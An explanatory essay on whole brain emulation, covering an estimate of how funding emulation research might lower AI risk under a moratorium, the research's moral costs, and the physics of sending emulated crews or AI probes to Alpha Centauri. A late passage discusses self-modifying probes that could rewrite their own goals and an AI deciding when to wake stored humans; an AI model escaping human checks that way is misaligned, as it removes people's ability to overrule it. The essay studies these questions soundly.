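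The possibility of brain-inspired AI makes the test harder to pass. If q is 20 per cent, p is 5 per cent and r is 10 per cent, emulation first has a total risk of 14.5 per cent. Suppose brain-inspired AI carries a risk of 30 per cent. Research then removes 5.5 percentage points of risk when it brings emulation first instead of AI built from scratch, but adds 10 when it brings brain-inspired AI first instead. To avoid raising the overall risk, the research would have to be nearly twice as likely to bring emulation first as to bring brain-inspired AI first.

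### When the money makes no difference

Binder mainly objects that spending on emulation now would hardly matter. If AGI comes first and nobody stops AI from improving, emulated people will arrive too late and cost too much to affect what happens. He therefore thinks the case for funding emulation is strongest if governments impose a moratorium after AGI exists, and AGI builds the emulation during the moratorium. Money spent today helps if it gets the emulation finished before the moratorium collapses.

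He estimates how much time $100 million would save at that stage.

| AGI arrives in | Months saved by all emulation research before AGI | Months saved by the extra $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 years | 3 | 0.1 |

The values in the last column stay small because, if AGI arrives later, the whole field has more time to make progress but the donation is a smaller part of it.

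To see what 0.3 months is worth, suppose the moratorium has the same chance h of collapsing each month. The probability that it lasts at least t months is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. Without the donation, emulation takes T months and arrives in time with probability e^(−hT). If the donation saves Δ months, the probability rises to e^(−h(T − Δ)). The gain is

e^(−h(T − Δ)) − e^(−hT) = e^(−hT) × (e^(hΔ) − 1)

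When Δ is small, this is very nearly hΔ × e^(−hT). The gain is small if h is tiny, because the moratorium would have lasted anyway, and small if h is large, because it collapses long before the emulation is ready. To find the value of h in between that makes the gain largest, take the derivative with respect to h, which is Δ × e^(−hT) × (1 − hT). It is zero when h = 1/T, that is, when the moratorium lasts on average as long as the emulation takes to build. Putting that value back in gives a maximum gain of

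Δ/(eT)

With Δ at 0.3 months and T at 12, the maximum gain is 0.3/32.6, or about 0.9 per cent. The gain falls to about 0.4 per cent if the moratorium would last five years on average, and to about 0.2 per cent if it would last three months on average. Binder uses 0.3 per cent as a more realistic figure.

He then multiplies by two more guesses. The first is a 1 per cent chance that emulated people turn out to be useful for safety and the world also agrees on a moratorium. The second is that, in that case, having them in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. By his estimate, $100 million would lower the overall risk by about three in a million.

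The algebra is sound, but every input is a guess. The estimated benefit is proportional to the chance of a moratorium, so putting that chance at 10 per cent makes the benefit ten times as large. Timing affects the result only through the ratio of Δ to T, so a donation that saved a tenth of the build time would be worth up to about 4 per cent whether the build took one year or thirty. The formula also underestimates the benefit of large savings. If research before AGI could cut a 12-month build to six months, the exact expression gives a maximum gain of 25 per cent. Binder thinks savings that large are unachievable because AGI would quickly redo most of the earlier work, though his figure for a late AGI is probably too low.

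A constant chance of collapse is another simplification. A treaty might have a fixed end date, or might weaken steadily as computers got cheaper. If the treaty were equally likely to end at any time between the ninth month and the fifteenth, saving 0.3 months would be worth 5 per cent.

The model also assumes that emulation research has no effect on the moratorium. According to the net-harm argument, such research would weaken a moratorium, because discoveries about the brain could help people build AI with small computers that inspectors would miss. With h at one-twelfth, an increase of less than 3 per cent in the monthly chance of collapse would cancel the benefit of saving 0.3 months.

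Binder still thinks that spending $10 million could be worthwhile. He estimates that it would save 0.15 months, compared with 0.3 months for $100 million and 0.5 months for $1 billion. The $10 million would therefore save about 30 times as much time per dollar as the $1 billion. The best use of a small sum might be research into whether to spend a large one. 80,000 Hours thinks such research could be extremely valuable, and knew of nobody working on it full time when it wrote its profile.

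### The moral costs of getting there

Binder's calculation leaves out any harm to the emulated people themselves, and it doesn't count what the research would do to volunteers and animals.

The first human scans would destroy the brain. A living volunteer would die, at least until somebody ran the copy, and permanently if the copy failed. Researchers could avoid killing anyone by scanning people who had already died and left their brains for preservation, but then they couldn't test the emulation against a living person they had recently studied. They would need more than one volunteer to study human values in general.

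An emulation that half works may be worse than one that fails completely. Binder suggests that incorrect learning rules might push the model into states that no living brain can reach. If such a model is conscious, it might suffer without anyone recognising it, especially if the parts that control speech don't work. Byrnes suggests running a flawed emulation for only a minute or so and asking it what feels wrong, to help correct its drives. That would limit the harm in each test, but the harm could add up over many tests. If 1,000 faulty versions each ran for a subjective week, they would live through about 19 years in total.

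Nobody knows whether these models would feel anything. 80,000 Hours treats the possible creation of artificial sentience as a separate concern that would remain even if emulation reduced the danger from AI. Researchers could lower the risk by testing small circuits first and agreeing in advance when to stop a run. Some risk would remain, because one of the things they most need to check is how a whole brain behaves over days.

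The research would harm animals long before it put any person at risk. Every complete connectome so far has come from a dead animal, and comparing trained brains with untrained ones would take many more. Recording from living animals often requires surgery or holding them still for hours. A careful programme would work on flies and fish, then mice and perhaps monkeys, before scanning a person, so protecting the human volunteer would mean harming more animals. An accurate mouse emulation might also be able to suffer, and researchers could make as many copies of it as they liked.

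## How emulated people could travel and settle in space

Writers on space travel like brain emulation mainly because an emulated crew wouldn't need living bodies. A living crew needs air, water, food and protection from radiation for the whole voyage, and a voyage to another star could take longer than a lifetime. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) puts the mass needed to carry one living person between the stars at about 100 tonnes. An emulated person could travel as data on a computer, which can withstand violent acceleration. The person wouldn't age, and would feel no time pass while the computer was off.

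### Tipler's prediction and the case for emulated crews

In a paper for a NASA workshop in 1997, the physicist Frank Tipler predicted that "no real human will ever traverse interstellar space" and that people will go only as emulations, according to the blog Centauri Dreams. He imagined a 100-gram payload that stored one bit in each atom, and thought it could hold 10,000 people at 10^20 bits each.

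*From 2100 to the End of Time*, a popular article by Tipler, describes ships of a kilogram or less that reach 90 per cent of light speed on "only a few kilograms of fuel". That would be enough only for a perfect rocket that never had to stop. A perfect antimatter rocket would need 3.4 kilograms of fuel to bring one kilogram up to that speed, or 18 kilograms to bring it up to speed and stop it again. With the more realistic antimatter engine that *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) assumes, it would need about 180 kilograms to do both.

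Tipler connects space travel to a larger theory, in which the universe eventually collapses and the laws of physics require our descendants to take control of it before then. *The Ultimate Rocket, the Ultimate Energy Source* (Tipler, 2024) still defends this theory. Armstrong and Sandberg use the standard view that the universe will keep expanding ever faster. The practical case for emulated travellers doesn't depend on either view.

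The more acceleration passengers can tolerate, the shorter a launcher can be. To bring a ship to a tenth of light speed at 3 g, about as much as a living crew could stand for days, a launcher would have to be 15 billion kilometres long, over three times the distance from the Sun to Neptune. At 10,000 g, which the electronics in guided artillery shells survive, it would have to be 4.6 million kilometres long, and the launch would take about five minutes. That is still 12 times the distance to the Moon, but it's much easier to imagine building. Emulated passengers could be switched off during the launch or feel ordinary gravity in a virtual world.

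Prisco makes a more practical case in *Why we should send uploaded astronauts on interstellar missions*, assuming that nobody will discover an exotic form of propulsion this century. A ship five light years away would wait ten years for an answer from Earth, so somebody or something on board has to make the decisions. Prisco suggests a crew of hundreds or even thousands of emulated people, who would keep each other company on a ship light enough for a laser to push by its sail. He would also accept a rougher copy of an astronaut, made by training a network on many people's brain scans and then adjusting it to match her. The copy might behave like her but lack most of her memories.

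Carboncopies' *Why We Should Send Uploaded Astronauts On Interstellar Missions* reviews Prisco's article and agrees with him, but notes that an emulated crew would still need power and material for repairs on the ship. When they arrive, some of the crew will want robot bodies, and all of them will need equipment to start an industry. The review also points out that a laser-driven sail can't stop unless somebody has already built another laser at the destination. In *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, an interview with Muehlhauser, Sandberg described another possible way to brake, a magnetic sail, which is a superconducting loop whose field drags against the thin gas between the stars. By one published estimate, it could slow a probe from 99 per cent of light speed to ordinary planetary speeds in about two centuries.

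### A journey to Alpha Centauri

Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is 4.37 light years away. At a tenth of light speed, the trip takes about 44 years. If the ship's computer ran the passengers at a thousandth of normal speed, it would feel like 16 days. At 1,000 times normal speed, which Hanson considers typical for emulated people, it would feel like 44,000 years, so people who usually run that fast would have a strong reason to slow down or pause.

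Relativity also slows a fast traveller's clock, but at a tenth of light speed it would shorten this trip by only 80 days for the traveller. The ship would need about 200,000 times as much kinetic energy to slow the clock a thousandfold, while slowing a computer by the same factor takes no extra kinetic energy.

A slower clock doesn't help the people left behind, who would still be 44 years older when the ship arrived. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) proposes that living travellers could avoid this problem if their whole civilisation orbited close to the black hole at the centre of the galaxy, where time would run 10,000 times slower. A trip across the galaxy would then take less than a lifetime for the people at home too. Emulated people could get the same effect if everyone at home agreed to slow their clocks, though any group that refused would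 end up decades of growth ahead of the rest.

Emulated passengers could also tolerate slower ships by running more slowly themselves. At 1 per cent of light speed, the trip to Alpha Centauri takes 437 years, but passengers running at a ten-thousandth of normal speed would experience it as 16 days. The ship would need only about a hundredth of the energy required at 10 per cent of light speed. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) suggests that small, slow probes could carry whole populations between the stars while remaining almost impossible to detect.

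A slowed crew would be bad at handling emergencies. At a thousandth of normal speed, the crew would wait only about three days for a reply to a message home, but a fire that burned for an hour would seem to last 3.6 seconds. Software could watch the ship and speed people up when they were needed. The crew could also take turns staying awake, if the ship had enough power.

### Storing people and running them

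Emulated people could weigh almost nothing in storage. The densest storage that Armstrong and Sandberg can reasonably imagine is a diamond in which carbon-12 atoms represent 0s and carbon-13 atoms represent 1s. It would hold 5 × 10^22 bits per gram. They allow 100 terabytes for a brain, which covers little more than its connections, so a gram would hold about 60 million people.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a full working model that can learn needs more like 5 petabytes. The raw images from the scan would take up far more. The table also includes DNA, which researchers have used to store data at 6 × 10^20 bits per gram.

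| What the ship carries for each person | Size | People per gram of diamond | People per gram of DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections only | 100 terabytes | 62 million | 750,000 |
| Full working model | 5 petabytes | 1.25 million | 15,000 |
| Raw images of the brain | 10^21 bytes | 6 | Less than one |

A cautious traveller might want to take the raw images in case the working model contained mistakes. Nobody can make or read the diamond, and the DNA experiment stored only 5.27 million bits, less than a megabyte. But a 5-petabyte person stored on today's memory cards would still weigh only a kilogram or two.

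Running those people is much harder than storing them. The memo's central estimate is that one emulated person needs 20,000 of today's AI chips. At about 700 watts each, the chips would draw 14 megawatts. Installed in ordinary eight-chip servers, which weigh about 130 kilograms each, they would weigh more than 300 tonnes. With present computers, a ship would therefore need more mass to run one emulated person than to carry a living one.

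The ship would also have to get rid of the heat, which in empty space it could do only by radiating it. A flat panel at 77 °C radiates about 1.7 kilowatts per square metre, counting both sides. To shed 14 megawatts, the ship would need more than 8,000 square metres of panels, an area larger than a football pitch, and a reactor would add its own waste heat. Prisco's crew of thousands, all awake on a miniature ship, would need computers vastly better than ours.

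Running a person slowly doesn't save energy for a given amount of experience. Sixteen days of life take about 5.4 million kilowatt-hours, whether the ship supplies 14 megawatts for 16 days or 14 kilowatts for 44 years. A reactor that turned a third of its heat into electricity would use about 0.7 kilograms of uranium-235 for this. Running slowly does allow smaller equipment. In principle, about 20 chips could work through the brain a piece at a time while the rest stays in slower storage. Stopping the passengers completely takes even fewer resources, and Hein (2014), in *Transcendence Going Interstellar*, suggests storing them until arrival for this reason.

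### What it costs to carry a gram

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know whether a civilisation could reach other galaxies, which requires much faster travel than a trip to Alpha Centauri. Their payload is a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself and other equipment from local material. They assume it weighs 30 grams, including its AI and robot arms. They don't think this is unreasonable, since an acorn weighs about a gram and can build an oak tree. Their upper limit is a 1980 design that weighs 500 tonnes.

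The probe gets its speed from a fixed launcher and carries a rocket only to stop. If the probe travels at speed v and the rocket's exhaust leaves at a fraction u of light speed, then

mass at launch / mass delivered = e^(artanh(v/c)/u)

where c is the speed of light. For a fission rocket they put u at 0.0397. At half light speed, artanh(v/c) is 0.549, and the ratio is about a million. The 30-gram replicator therefore needs a probe of about 31 tonnes, and each extra gram adds about a tonne. That tonne would buy room for 1.25 million people at 5 petabytes each, if the diamond storage worked.

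The same formula gives much lower costs for slower trips.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Years to Alpha Centauri | Grams at launch per gram delivered, fission rocket | Grams at launch per gram delivered, fusion rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 44 | 13 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 22 | 165 | 11 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 1 million | 670 |

Armstrong and Sandberg say the two weakest assumptions in their design are the efficiency of the rocket and the amount of dust in the way. They assume that the fission rocket uses 90 per cent of its fuel's energy and consists almost entirely of fuel. If the exhaust came out at half the speed they assume, the ratio of the rocket's starting mass to its final mass would be squared. At half light speed, each gram of final mass would then need a starting mass of a million tonnes instead of one tonne. At a tenth of light speed, it would need about 160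 grams instead of 13, which is much more manageable. Emulated passengers who can slow or stop their clocks have little reason to use the extra fuel for a faster trip.

At a tenth of light speed, a one-tonne ship with a fission rocket could deliver 80 kilograms. If the launcher wasted half its energy, launching the ship would take as much energy as the world now uses in half a day. Delivering the 500-tonne replicator would take a ship of about 6,300 tonnes and as much energy as the world now uses in nine years. The replicator's mass could therefore determine whether the mission is practical, while the mass of the stored people hardly matters. Fission rockets also can't be made very small, because a reactor needs at least some kilograms of fuel to work.

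For their intergalactic launches, Armstrong and Sandberg imagine dismantling Mercury to build a swarm of mirrors and generators around the Sun. They calculate that self-replicating machines could do this in about 31 years. The swarm could then use six hours of the Sun's output to launch 1.5 billion fusion probes, two for each of 760 million galaxies. Using the 500-tonne replicator instead would take 11,400 years. A single settlement at Alpha Centauri would not require a project of this size.

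As long as computers keep getting lighter, planners also have a reason to delay launching, because a later mission could carry a lighter payload. The mission may therefore never leave. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* describes this "waiting paradox" for probes that carry advanced AI, and it applies to emulated crews too.

### Hein's mission designs

Hein, an aerospace engineer, worked out several ways to combine emulated people with machines that build a colony. In the simplest, one ship carries both, and the people wake up after the machines build a base. In the second, a builder ship goes ahead, and the people leave on another ship only after they hear that the base works. In the third, the builder ship constructs a receiver, and the people follow as a signal. A fourth sends the signal through a wormhole, which is pure speculation because nobody knows whether wormholes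 exist.

The table compares the three designs for Alpha Centauri, assuming ships travel at a tenth of light speed and machines take 20 years to build the base. In the second and third designs, nobody leaves until news of success reaches Earth.

| Design | First settlers start living there | Journey time for later settlers |
|---|---|---|
| One ship | Year 64 | 44 years |
| Builder ship first, people on a second ship | Year 112 | 44 years |
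| Builder ship first, people sent as data | Year 74 | About 6 years |

The single ship gets people there soonest, but nobody can wake them if the machines fail. Hein points out that the second ship could use a different engine and travel faster than the builder, which leaves less time for something on board to break. At twice the speed, its passengers would arrive in year 90. With the receiver, the first settlers arrive about ten years later than they would on the single ship, but everyone after them benefits greatly.

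The risk would matter less if copies of the travellers stayed on Earth, because losing a ship might then be more like losing a chance than losing a life. But readers of the Centauri Dreams post argued in the comments about whether a copy would be the same person, and someone who thought it wouldn't be would see little point in going. Prisco finds the question irrelevant and writes that he would be honoured if a copy of him joined the first mission, even if it was only a copy.

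### Sending people as data

A trip by signal would feel instantaneous to the traveller. *Is Interstellar travel to an exoplanet Possible?* (2013) explains that the journey would actually take as long as light needs to cover the distance, plus the time to encode, send and reconstruct the person.

Sending a description of a human brain down to its molecules would take about six minutes to one year on Hein's assumptions, not the hour to ten years he states. He assumes 10^22 to 10^27 bits of information and a data rate of 3 × 10^19 bits a second. He was answering an earlier calculation that put the information in a brain at 2.6 × 10^42 bits, which would take far longer than the age of the universe to send. That calculation used a theoretical limit for describing a brain down to the quantum level, and Hein reasonably doubts that anyone needs so much detail.

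His data rate is very optimistic. Visible light oscillates about 5 × 10^14 times a second, so reaching that rate at one bit per oscillation would take 60,000 separate beams. But emulated settlers would need less data than he asks for. A 5-petabyte emulated person is 4 × 10^16 bits, which would take 15 months to send at a billion bits a second, about the speed of a good home internet connection.

Even that speed is hard to reach over such a distance. Alpha Centauri is about 9,000 times as far away as Neptune, so with the same transmitter and receiver, a signal from there would be 80 million times weaker. Very large mirrors could make up for this. If green laser light travelled from one kilometre-wide mirror to another, about one part in 700 million of the light would reach the receiver. If the receiver needed one particle of light for each bit, sending a person would take only about 3 kilowatt-hours.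 Losses in the equipment and glare from the Sun would raise the energy needed a lot, but energy doesn't look like the main obstacle. Somebody would first have to build a kilometre-wide mirror at Alpha Centauri, and then the beam would have to be pointed at it accurately.

The beam would be about 50,000 kilometres wide when it arrived. Anyone else in its path with a good enough receiver could record the travellers, so they would be wise to encrypt themselves.

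### Dust and radiation

A grain of dust can wreck a fast ship. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a probe that can survive an impact of 800 kilojoules, about the energy of a grenade blast. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing a billionth of a gram would destroy it. At a tenth of light speed, the grain would have to be about 1,200 times heavier, which would make it roughly a tenth of a millimetre across.

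To limit collisions with dust, they propose folding the probe until its cross-section is only a square centimetre, and sending spares. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that dust inside our galaxy can be millions of times denser than between galaxies, but that an unshielded probe might still travel about 1,000 parsecs, or 3,300 light years. Alpha Centauri is well within that range. A ship with radiators the size of a football pitch would hit much more dust, which is another reason to keep the passengers in storage.

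Radiation is a slower threat. Prisco says that an emulated crew wouldn't need shielding, but a reader of Centauri Dreams argued that it might need more shielding than a living crew would. The tiny switches in a fast computer are more fragile than synapses, which can survive a hit from a cosmic ray, and they can't repair themselves as living cells do. The reader suggested keeping several copies of each person on machines millions of kilometres apart.

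Carrying several copies of each stored person protects the data well against radiation. Suppose, for illustration, that each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping during the 44-year flight. A single 5-petabyte copy would arrive with about 40 billion wrong bits. If the ship carries three copies and takes a majority vote on every bit, an error remains only when at least two copies have flipped the same bit. If p is the small chance that a bit flips, the probability of this is about 3p², which leaves about 120,000 wrong bits. With five copies, the probability is about 10p³, and the average number of wrong bits falls below one. Bits are more likely to flip on longer flights, which therefore need more copies or regular repairs.

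If a computer compared three copies every year and corrected them, the number of errors would fall from 120,000 to under 3,000. But some equipment on the ship would have to stay on for the whole flight, and radiation can damage that too.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. In a memory that stores a bit in every atom, one cosmic ray could knock many neighbouring atoms out of place, so the copies would have to be kept apart. Some errors also matter more than others. A small error in a synapse's strength would be indistinguishable from the brain's normal noise, but damage to the program that runs the brain could stop the person from waking.

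### What the settlers would have to build

The first job on arrival is to build enough power and computing for people to live on. Hein suggests waking a small group to study the new system and decide what to do. They would mine material and make more computers so that more people could wake up. If machines could do the early work alone, everyone might stay in storage for decades without noticing.

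With today's computers, a large settlement would need an enormous industry. A thousand emulated people running at normal speed would use 20 million chips and 14 gigawatts. Supplying that power would take about 41 square kilometres of solar panels of ordinary efficiency at the Earth's distance from the Sun. If Carlsmith is right that 15 chips could do the useful work of a brain, and someone learned how to simplify emulated people that far, the settlement would need only about 10 megawatts.

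Self-replicating machines could in principle grow into such an industry from a very small start. Going from 30 grams of machinery to the 300 tonnes of servers that one person needs takes about 23 doublings, which would take two years at one doubling a month or 23 years at one a year. But the machines would have to make all their own parts, including computer chips, which on Earth come from a supply chain of thousands of companies. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines will eventually be able to do any task people can do. The 1980 replicator, which its designer based on much more conservative technology, would take 500 years to make one copy of itself.

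The settlers would also have to decide whether they wanted bodies. Those happy in a virtual world would need only computers, power and robots to maintain the equipment. Robot bodies would take more material, though a factory that could build mining machines could probably build those too. Hein hopes to grow biological humans, either from embryos carried on the ship or by building a body and writing an emulated person's memories into its brain. Using embryos would require artificial wombs and adults of some kind to raise the children. Writing memories into a living brain would mean setting trillions of synapses one by one, and nobody knows how to do that.

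## Whether emulated people or artificial minds would settle space

Emulated people could reach other stars far more easily than living ones, but AI built from scratch could make the same trip, probably with a smaller computer. An expedition could carry AI alone, or a crew of emulated people who made the decisions. Alternatively, AI could run the ship and the construction while people stayed in storage until they had somewhere to live.

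| Expedition | Who decides on arrival | Minds that must run before there is local industry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | The AI | The AI | Nobody human ever arrives |
| Emulated people in charge | The crew | Several emulated people | Their computers are heavy |
| AI in charge, people stored | The AI, until it wakes the passengers | The AI | The passengers depend on the AI to wake them |

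How capable the AI has to be depends on the job. In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and the science fiction writer Stephen Baxter describe four kinds of probe:

- An Explorer carries out a science mission that people planned in advance, and does badly in surroundings unlike those it was trained on.
- A Philosopher plans its own research, tests its own hypotheses and may build copies of itself from local material.
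- A Founder builds on a large scale, up to habitats for people or even a changed planet.
- An Ambassador makes contact with aliens on humanity's behalf.

Hein and Baxter think most probes could manage with narrow AI, but that a Founder, the kind of probe needed for settlement, would need broad abilities at or above the human level, because large systems fail in ways nobody planned for. Sandberg suggested to Muehlhauser that space mining and engineering might need less general intelligence, since many animals build elaborate structures without much of it. Simple machines might well lay out solar panels, but working out why the first chip factory produced only scrap would take more intelligence. An emulated engineer could do that, so an expedition with people in charge might not need AGI.

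### The weight of a thinking machine

Hein and Baxter assume that human-level AI would need as much computing as a simulated brain, which they put at 10^20 operations a second. They estimate the weight of such a probe in 2050 as follows:

1. MareNostrum, a supercomputer in Barcelona, managed 2.5 × 10^10 operations a second per kilogram.
2. They expect that figure to rise 100,000-fold by 2050, to 2.5 × 10^15. Counting from 2016, when Hein first published the calculation, that means doubling about every two years.
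3. Dividing 10^20 by 2.5 × 10^15 gives a computer of 40,000 kilograms, or 40 tonnes.
4. If the computer draws 100 megawatts, solar cells that supply a kilowatt per kilogram weigh 100 tonnes. Radiators to get rid of the heat weigh another 100.
5. Everything else adds 20 tonnes, for a total of 260.

The weak point is the computer's power requirement, which they think could be anything from 1 megawatt to 100 gigawatts, depending on how far chips improve. By the same arithmetic, the probe would weigh between 62 and about 200,000 tonnes. They themselves conclude that it would weigh dozens to hundreds of tonnes between 2050 and 2060, which is roughly when an AI probe would become lighter than the 100 tonnes they allow for carrying one living person. Because the solar cells would be useless between the stars, the AI would stay off during the flight and turn on close to the new sun.

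Hardware has so far kept up with the forecast. A server with eight H100 chips does about 4 × 10^12 operations a second per kilogram, about 165 times MareNostrum's figure, whereas doubling every two years would have given a 32-fold gain by 2026. The comparison overstates the gain, because supercomputer ratings use more precise arithmetic and a bare server has no cooling plant or protection from radiation. Reaching the 2050 figure would take another 600-fold improvement, or about 18 years of doubling every two years, if chipmakers can sustain that pace.

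The 100-megawatt power target looks easier to meet. The computer would draw about a gigawatt if built from H100s, so chips need to become only ten times as efficient. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) cites a trend in which computing per unit of energy doubled every 1.57 years. A tenfold gain would take about five years at that rate, or about 16 years at a third of it. Cooling may be harder, since a 40-tonne computer drawing 100 megawatts would give off nearly 60 times as much heat per kilogram as the chips in an H100 server do.

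The assumption that AI needs as much computing as an emulation is probably wrong. On the figures from Binder and Carlsmith, running an emulated person takes about 20,000 H100s, while an AI might do the same useful thinking on 15. If an emulation needs 1,000 times as much computing as an AI, the same method gives very different weights.

| Hardware | Emulated person, 10^20 operations a second | AI of equal ability, 10^17 operations a second |
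|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 38,000 tonnes | 38 tonnes |
| Hein and Baxter's hardware of 2050 | 260 tonnes | 260 kilograms |

The weights in both columns may be too high, because 20,000 H100s do only about 10^18 operations a second. But the gap between the columns is ten doublings, or about 20 years of progress at the assumed rate, so an AI probe could fly two decades before a ship of the same weight could carry one waking emulated person. Once the AI's computer weighs only 260 kilograms, the mining and manufacturing machines will probably weigh more than it does.

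The penalty applies only to people who have to be awake before the settlement can make its own computers. Stored people weigh almost nothing, so anyone already sending an AI could easily send them too. But the settlement could run 1,000 AIs of equal ability in place of each emulated person, so whoever was in charge would have a continuing reason to leave the stored people asleep.

### Whether fast minds would pay for the trip

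Hanson pointed out in 1994 that to emulated people who think much faster than we do, settling space would seem "a slower and more forbidding prospect". At 1,000 times human speed, they would experience a 43-minute wait for a message to reach the Moon and come back. A six-month trip to Mars would last 500 subjective years, and a 44-year flight to Alpha Centauri would last 44,000.

The passengers can avoid this by slowing down or going into storage, as Tipler's travellers do in Centauri Dreams' *Small Town Among the Stars* (2012). The problem is harder for the people who stay behind, who must either wait longer for the ship than recorded history has lasted or slow down too and fall behind everyone who doesn't.

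Fast minds would also have financial reasons not to fund a settlement ship. Hanson noted that ordinary interest rates would look tiny to them, which would discourage any long investment. At 5 per cent a year, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed earns 0.005 per cent per subjective year. If the economy sped up to match, interest rates would rise, but the ship would then have to match the returns on investments at home. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, money invested for 44 years grows about 7.6-fold, and a settlement might conceivably repay that. If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson later predicted, the ship would have to return 10^159 times its cost.

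No economy could grow that fast for 44 years. If energy use doubled every month along with economic output, it would exceed the Sun's total power output in less than four years. Growth would have to slow, and distant resources would then look more attractive. So the objection is strongest during the boom and much weaker for the long period afterwards. Hanson also thought that high interest rates would tempt slow people to save, and a passenger in storage is an extreme case of a slow person. She could leave her savings invested at home and use them later to buy new designs, which Earth could send by radio or laser.

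Some people doubt that beings so unlike us would want to go to space at all. Centauri Dreams' *Human Outcomes Among the Stars* (2008) finds little enthusiasm for star travel among transhumanists, who hope to use technology to change what humans are, and asks why anyone who could create a whole existence for herself would go. The space historian Roger Launius told Reichhardt, in *Will Robots Replace Astronauts?*, that the truest exploration might be of one's own self-awareness, which needn't involve going anywhere, and that astronauts found nothing on the Moon that made people want to go back. Emulated people would have an extra reason to stay at home, because an AI probe could send back what Hein and Baxter call a "world model", a simulation of the star system it reached that is detailed enough to explore virtually.

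But a preference for virtual worlds can keep space empty only if nearly everybody shares it. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a calculation by the astronomer David Kipping that if self-copying probes spread at a tenth of light speed, one launch for every 240,000 galaxies would have been enough to fill half the universe by now. Similarly, within one civilisation, a thousand emulated people who want to leave may do so even if a billion others prefer their virtual worlds.

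Armstrong and Sandberg list several motives that might lead such a group, or a government, to settle space. Some people want to spread life or a religion, and others want to escape their rulers. Those rulers might expand first to prevent the escape. A civilisation might also spread out to survive a nearby supernova, or to keep someone it trusts less from taking the stars. None of these motives depends on profit, and an AI could act on any of them if its owner told it to.

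No group of enthusiasts could pay for the energy to launch a one-tonne ship, which equals half a day of the world's present use. If energy use grew a thousandfold, the launch would take only 43 seconds' worth. If one willing launcher is enough, as Kipping's result suggests, and we see no sign of any, then either nobody else is out there or the trip is harder than it looks. A reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that nobody knows whether a probe could survive the voyage and keep making good copies of itself.

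### What people would add

If AI can do the work, sending people needs another justification. Hsu's *Merging Man and Machine to Reach the Stars* (2008) reports that Launius and his co-author Howard McCurdy consider five reasons for going into space: science, commerce, national security, prestige and the survival of the species. They conclude that only survival requires humans.

It is unclear whether emulated settlers would count as the survival of the species. McCurdy told Reichhardt that even people living on Mars would not remain *Homo sapiens*, so anyone planning to spread humanity has to ask which human traits would spread. Emulated settlers would bring human memories, friendships and emotional reactions, but no genes. AI trained on human writing would also bring much of human culture, but it might have learned what people say about grief without having anything that works like grief.

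Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) predicts that machine "descendants" will make the first voyages and that people will find it hard to see themselves in them. It suggests making the payload as close to human as possible. Young people may identify with machines more easily. In surveys that Hsu describes, 18-to-24-year-olds largely opposed sending humans to Mars and were more excited by robots. But accepting machines as humanity's heirs goes much further than liking a rover that belongs to a team on Earth and sends its pictures home.

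Emulated people in robot bodies could also help to raise living children, and would at least remember having been children themselves. A Founder probe might grow the children from frozen embryos, or from DNA printed from data. Hein and Baxter discuss a proposal to have androids raise them, and report a prediction by the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall that children with no adults around them would develop so badly that the group would die out. Today's language models talk far better than the software in the android proposal, but nobody knows whether a child could grow up normally with only machines for company.

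Another reason to send people is to keep humans in control, because Earth is too far away to make the decisions. The builders could try to decide everything beforehand, and Armstrong and Sandberg think a single decision-maker could give probes programming that never changes. That works only if the instructions suit whatever the probes find. The alternative is a probe that can learn and rewrite itself. Hein and Baxter describe a design that changes its own code only after proving that the new version will achieve its current goals better. But the design can also change those goals, and they treat keeping it safe as an open problem.

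People on board could notice that an instruction no longer made sense and overrule it, but only if some of them were awake and had their own way to stop the machines. If the AI decided when to wake them, they would not be a check on it. A human crew would not give Earth much control either, because settlers four light years away would be very hard to overrule. Sending people makes it more likely that humans will run the settlement, though the people who paid for it may not like the results.

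The last reason is that many people care whether anyone will be there to enjoy settled space. Wiley's *Mind Uploading and the Question of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (2018) starts from the premise that only consciousness can give the universe a purpose. If that is right and AI isn't conscious, an AI-only expedition could fill the galaxy with machinery that matters to nobody. Mindplex's *Should we still want biological space colonists (Part 2)?* argues that we might consider AI conscious once it can pass for human in conversation, and that hardy, repairable robots would then be the logical choice to send. But passing for human is weak evidence of consciousness, because a system trained on human conversation could do it whether or not it felt anything.

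Emulated people look like the safer choice here, since they copy the only kind of system we know to be conscious. But Hein points out that copying a mind makes sense only if a mind is a program that can run on different hardware. Some philosophers and AI researchers think a mind depends on a body, or on the brain's physical make-up. If they are right, an emulated crew might be no more conscious than the ship's AI.

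### Whether the copy is the person who left

Suppose a company scans a woman's brain, destroying it, and sends the emulation to Alpha Centauri. Tipler sees no difference between an emulation and the thing it emulates. On his view, a person is a pattern of memories and character, so the woman herself makes the trip. Another view is that a person is a particular living brain, in which case she died in the scanner and the traveler is someone else who remembers her life. Asking the emulation can't show which view is right, because she would sincerely claim to be the original either way.

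Copying is a problem for the pattern view. If the company also runs a second copy on Earth, both have the same claim to be the original, but they are now two people with separate thoughts. Some conclude that one person can continue as two, and others that a matching pattern isn't enough to make someone the same person. The brain view has difficulty with gradual replacement. If surgeons replaced her neurons with artificial ones, a few at a time, and she noticed nothing, it would be difficult to say which operation killed her. The 2009 survey of philosophers showed that the pattern view is respectable but far from generally accepted.

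The dispute matters most to people who want to see another star themselves, and less to those who only want human minds to be there, since a settlement of copies would have just as many. An emulated person would already have moved between computers many times, so moving to a ship's computer might seem no different to her. Many biological people would refuse to be scanned because they hold the brain view, but by the time ships leave, most of the candidates may be people who have already rejected it.

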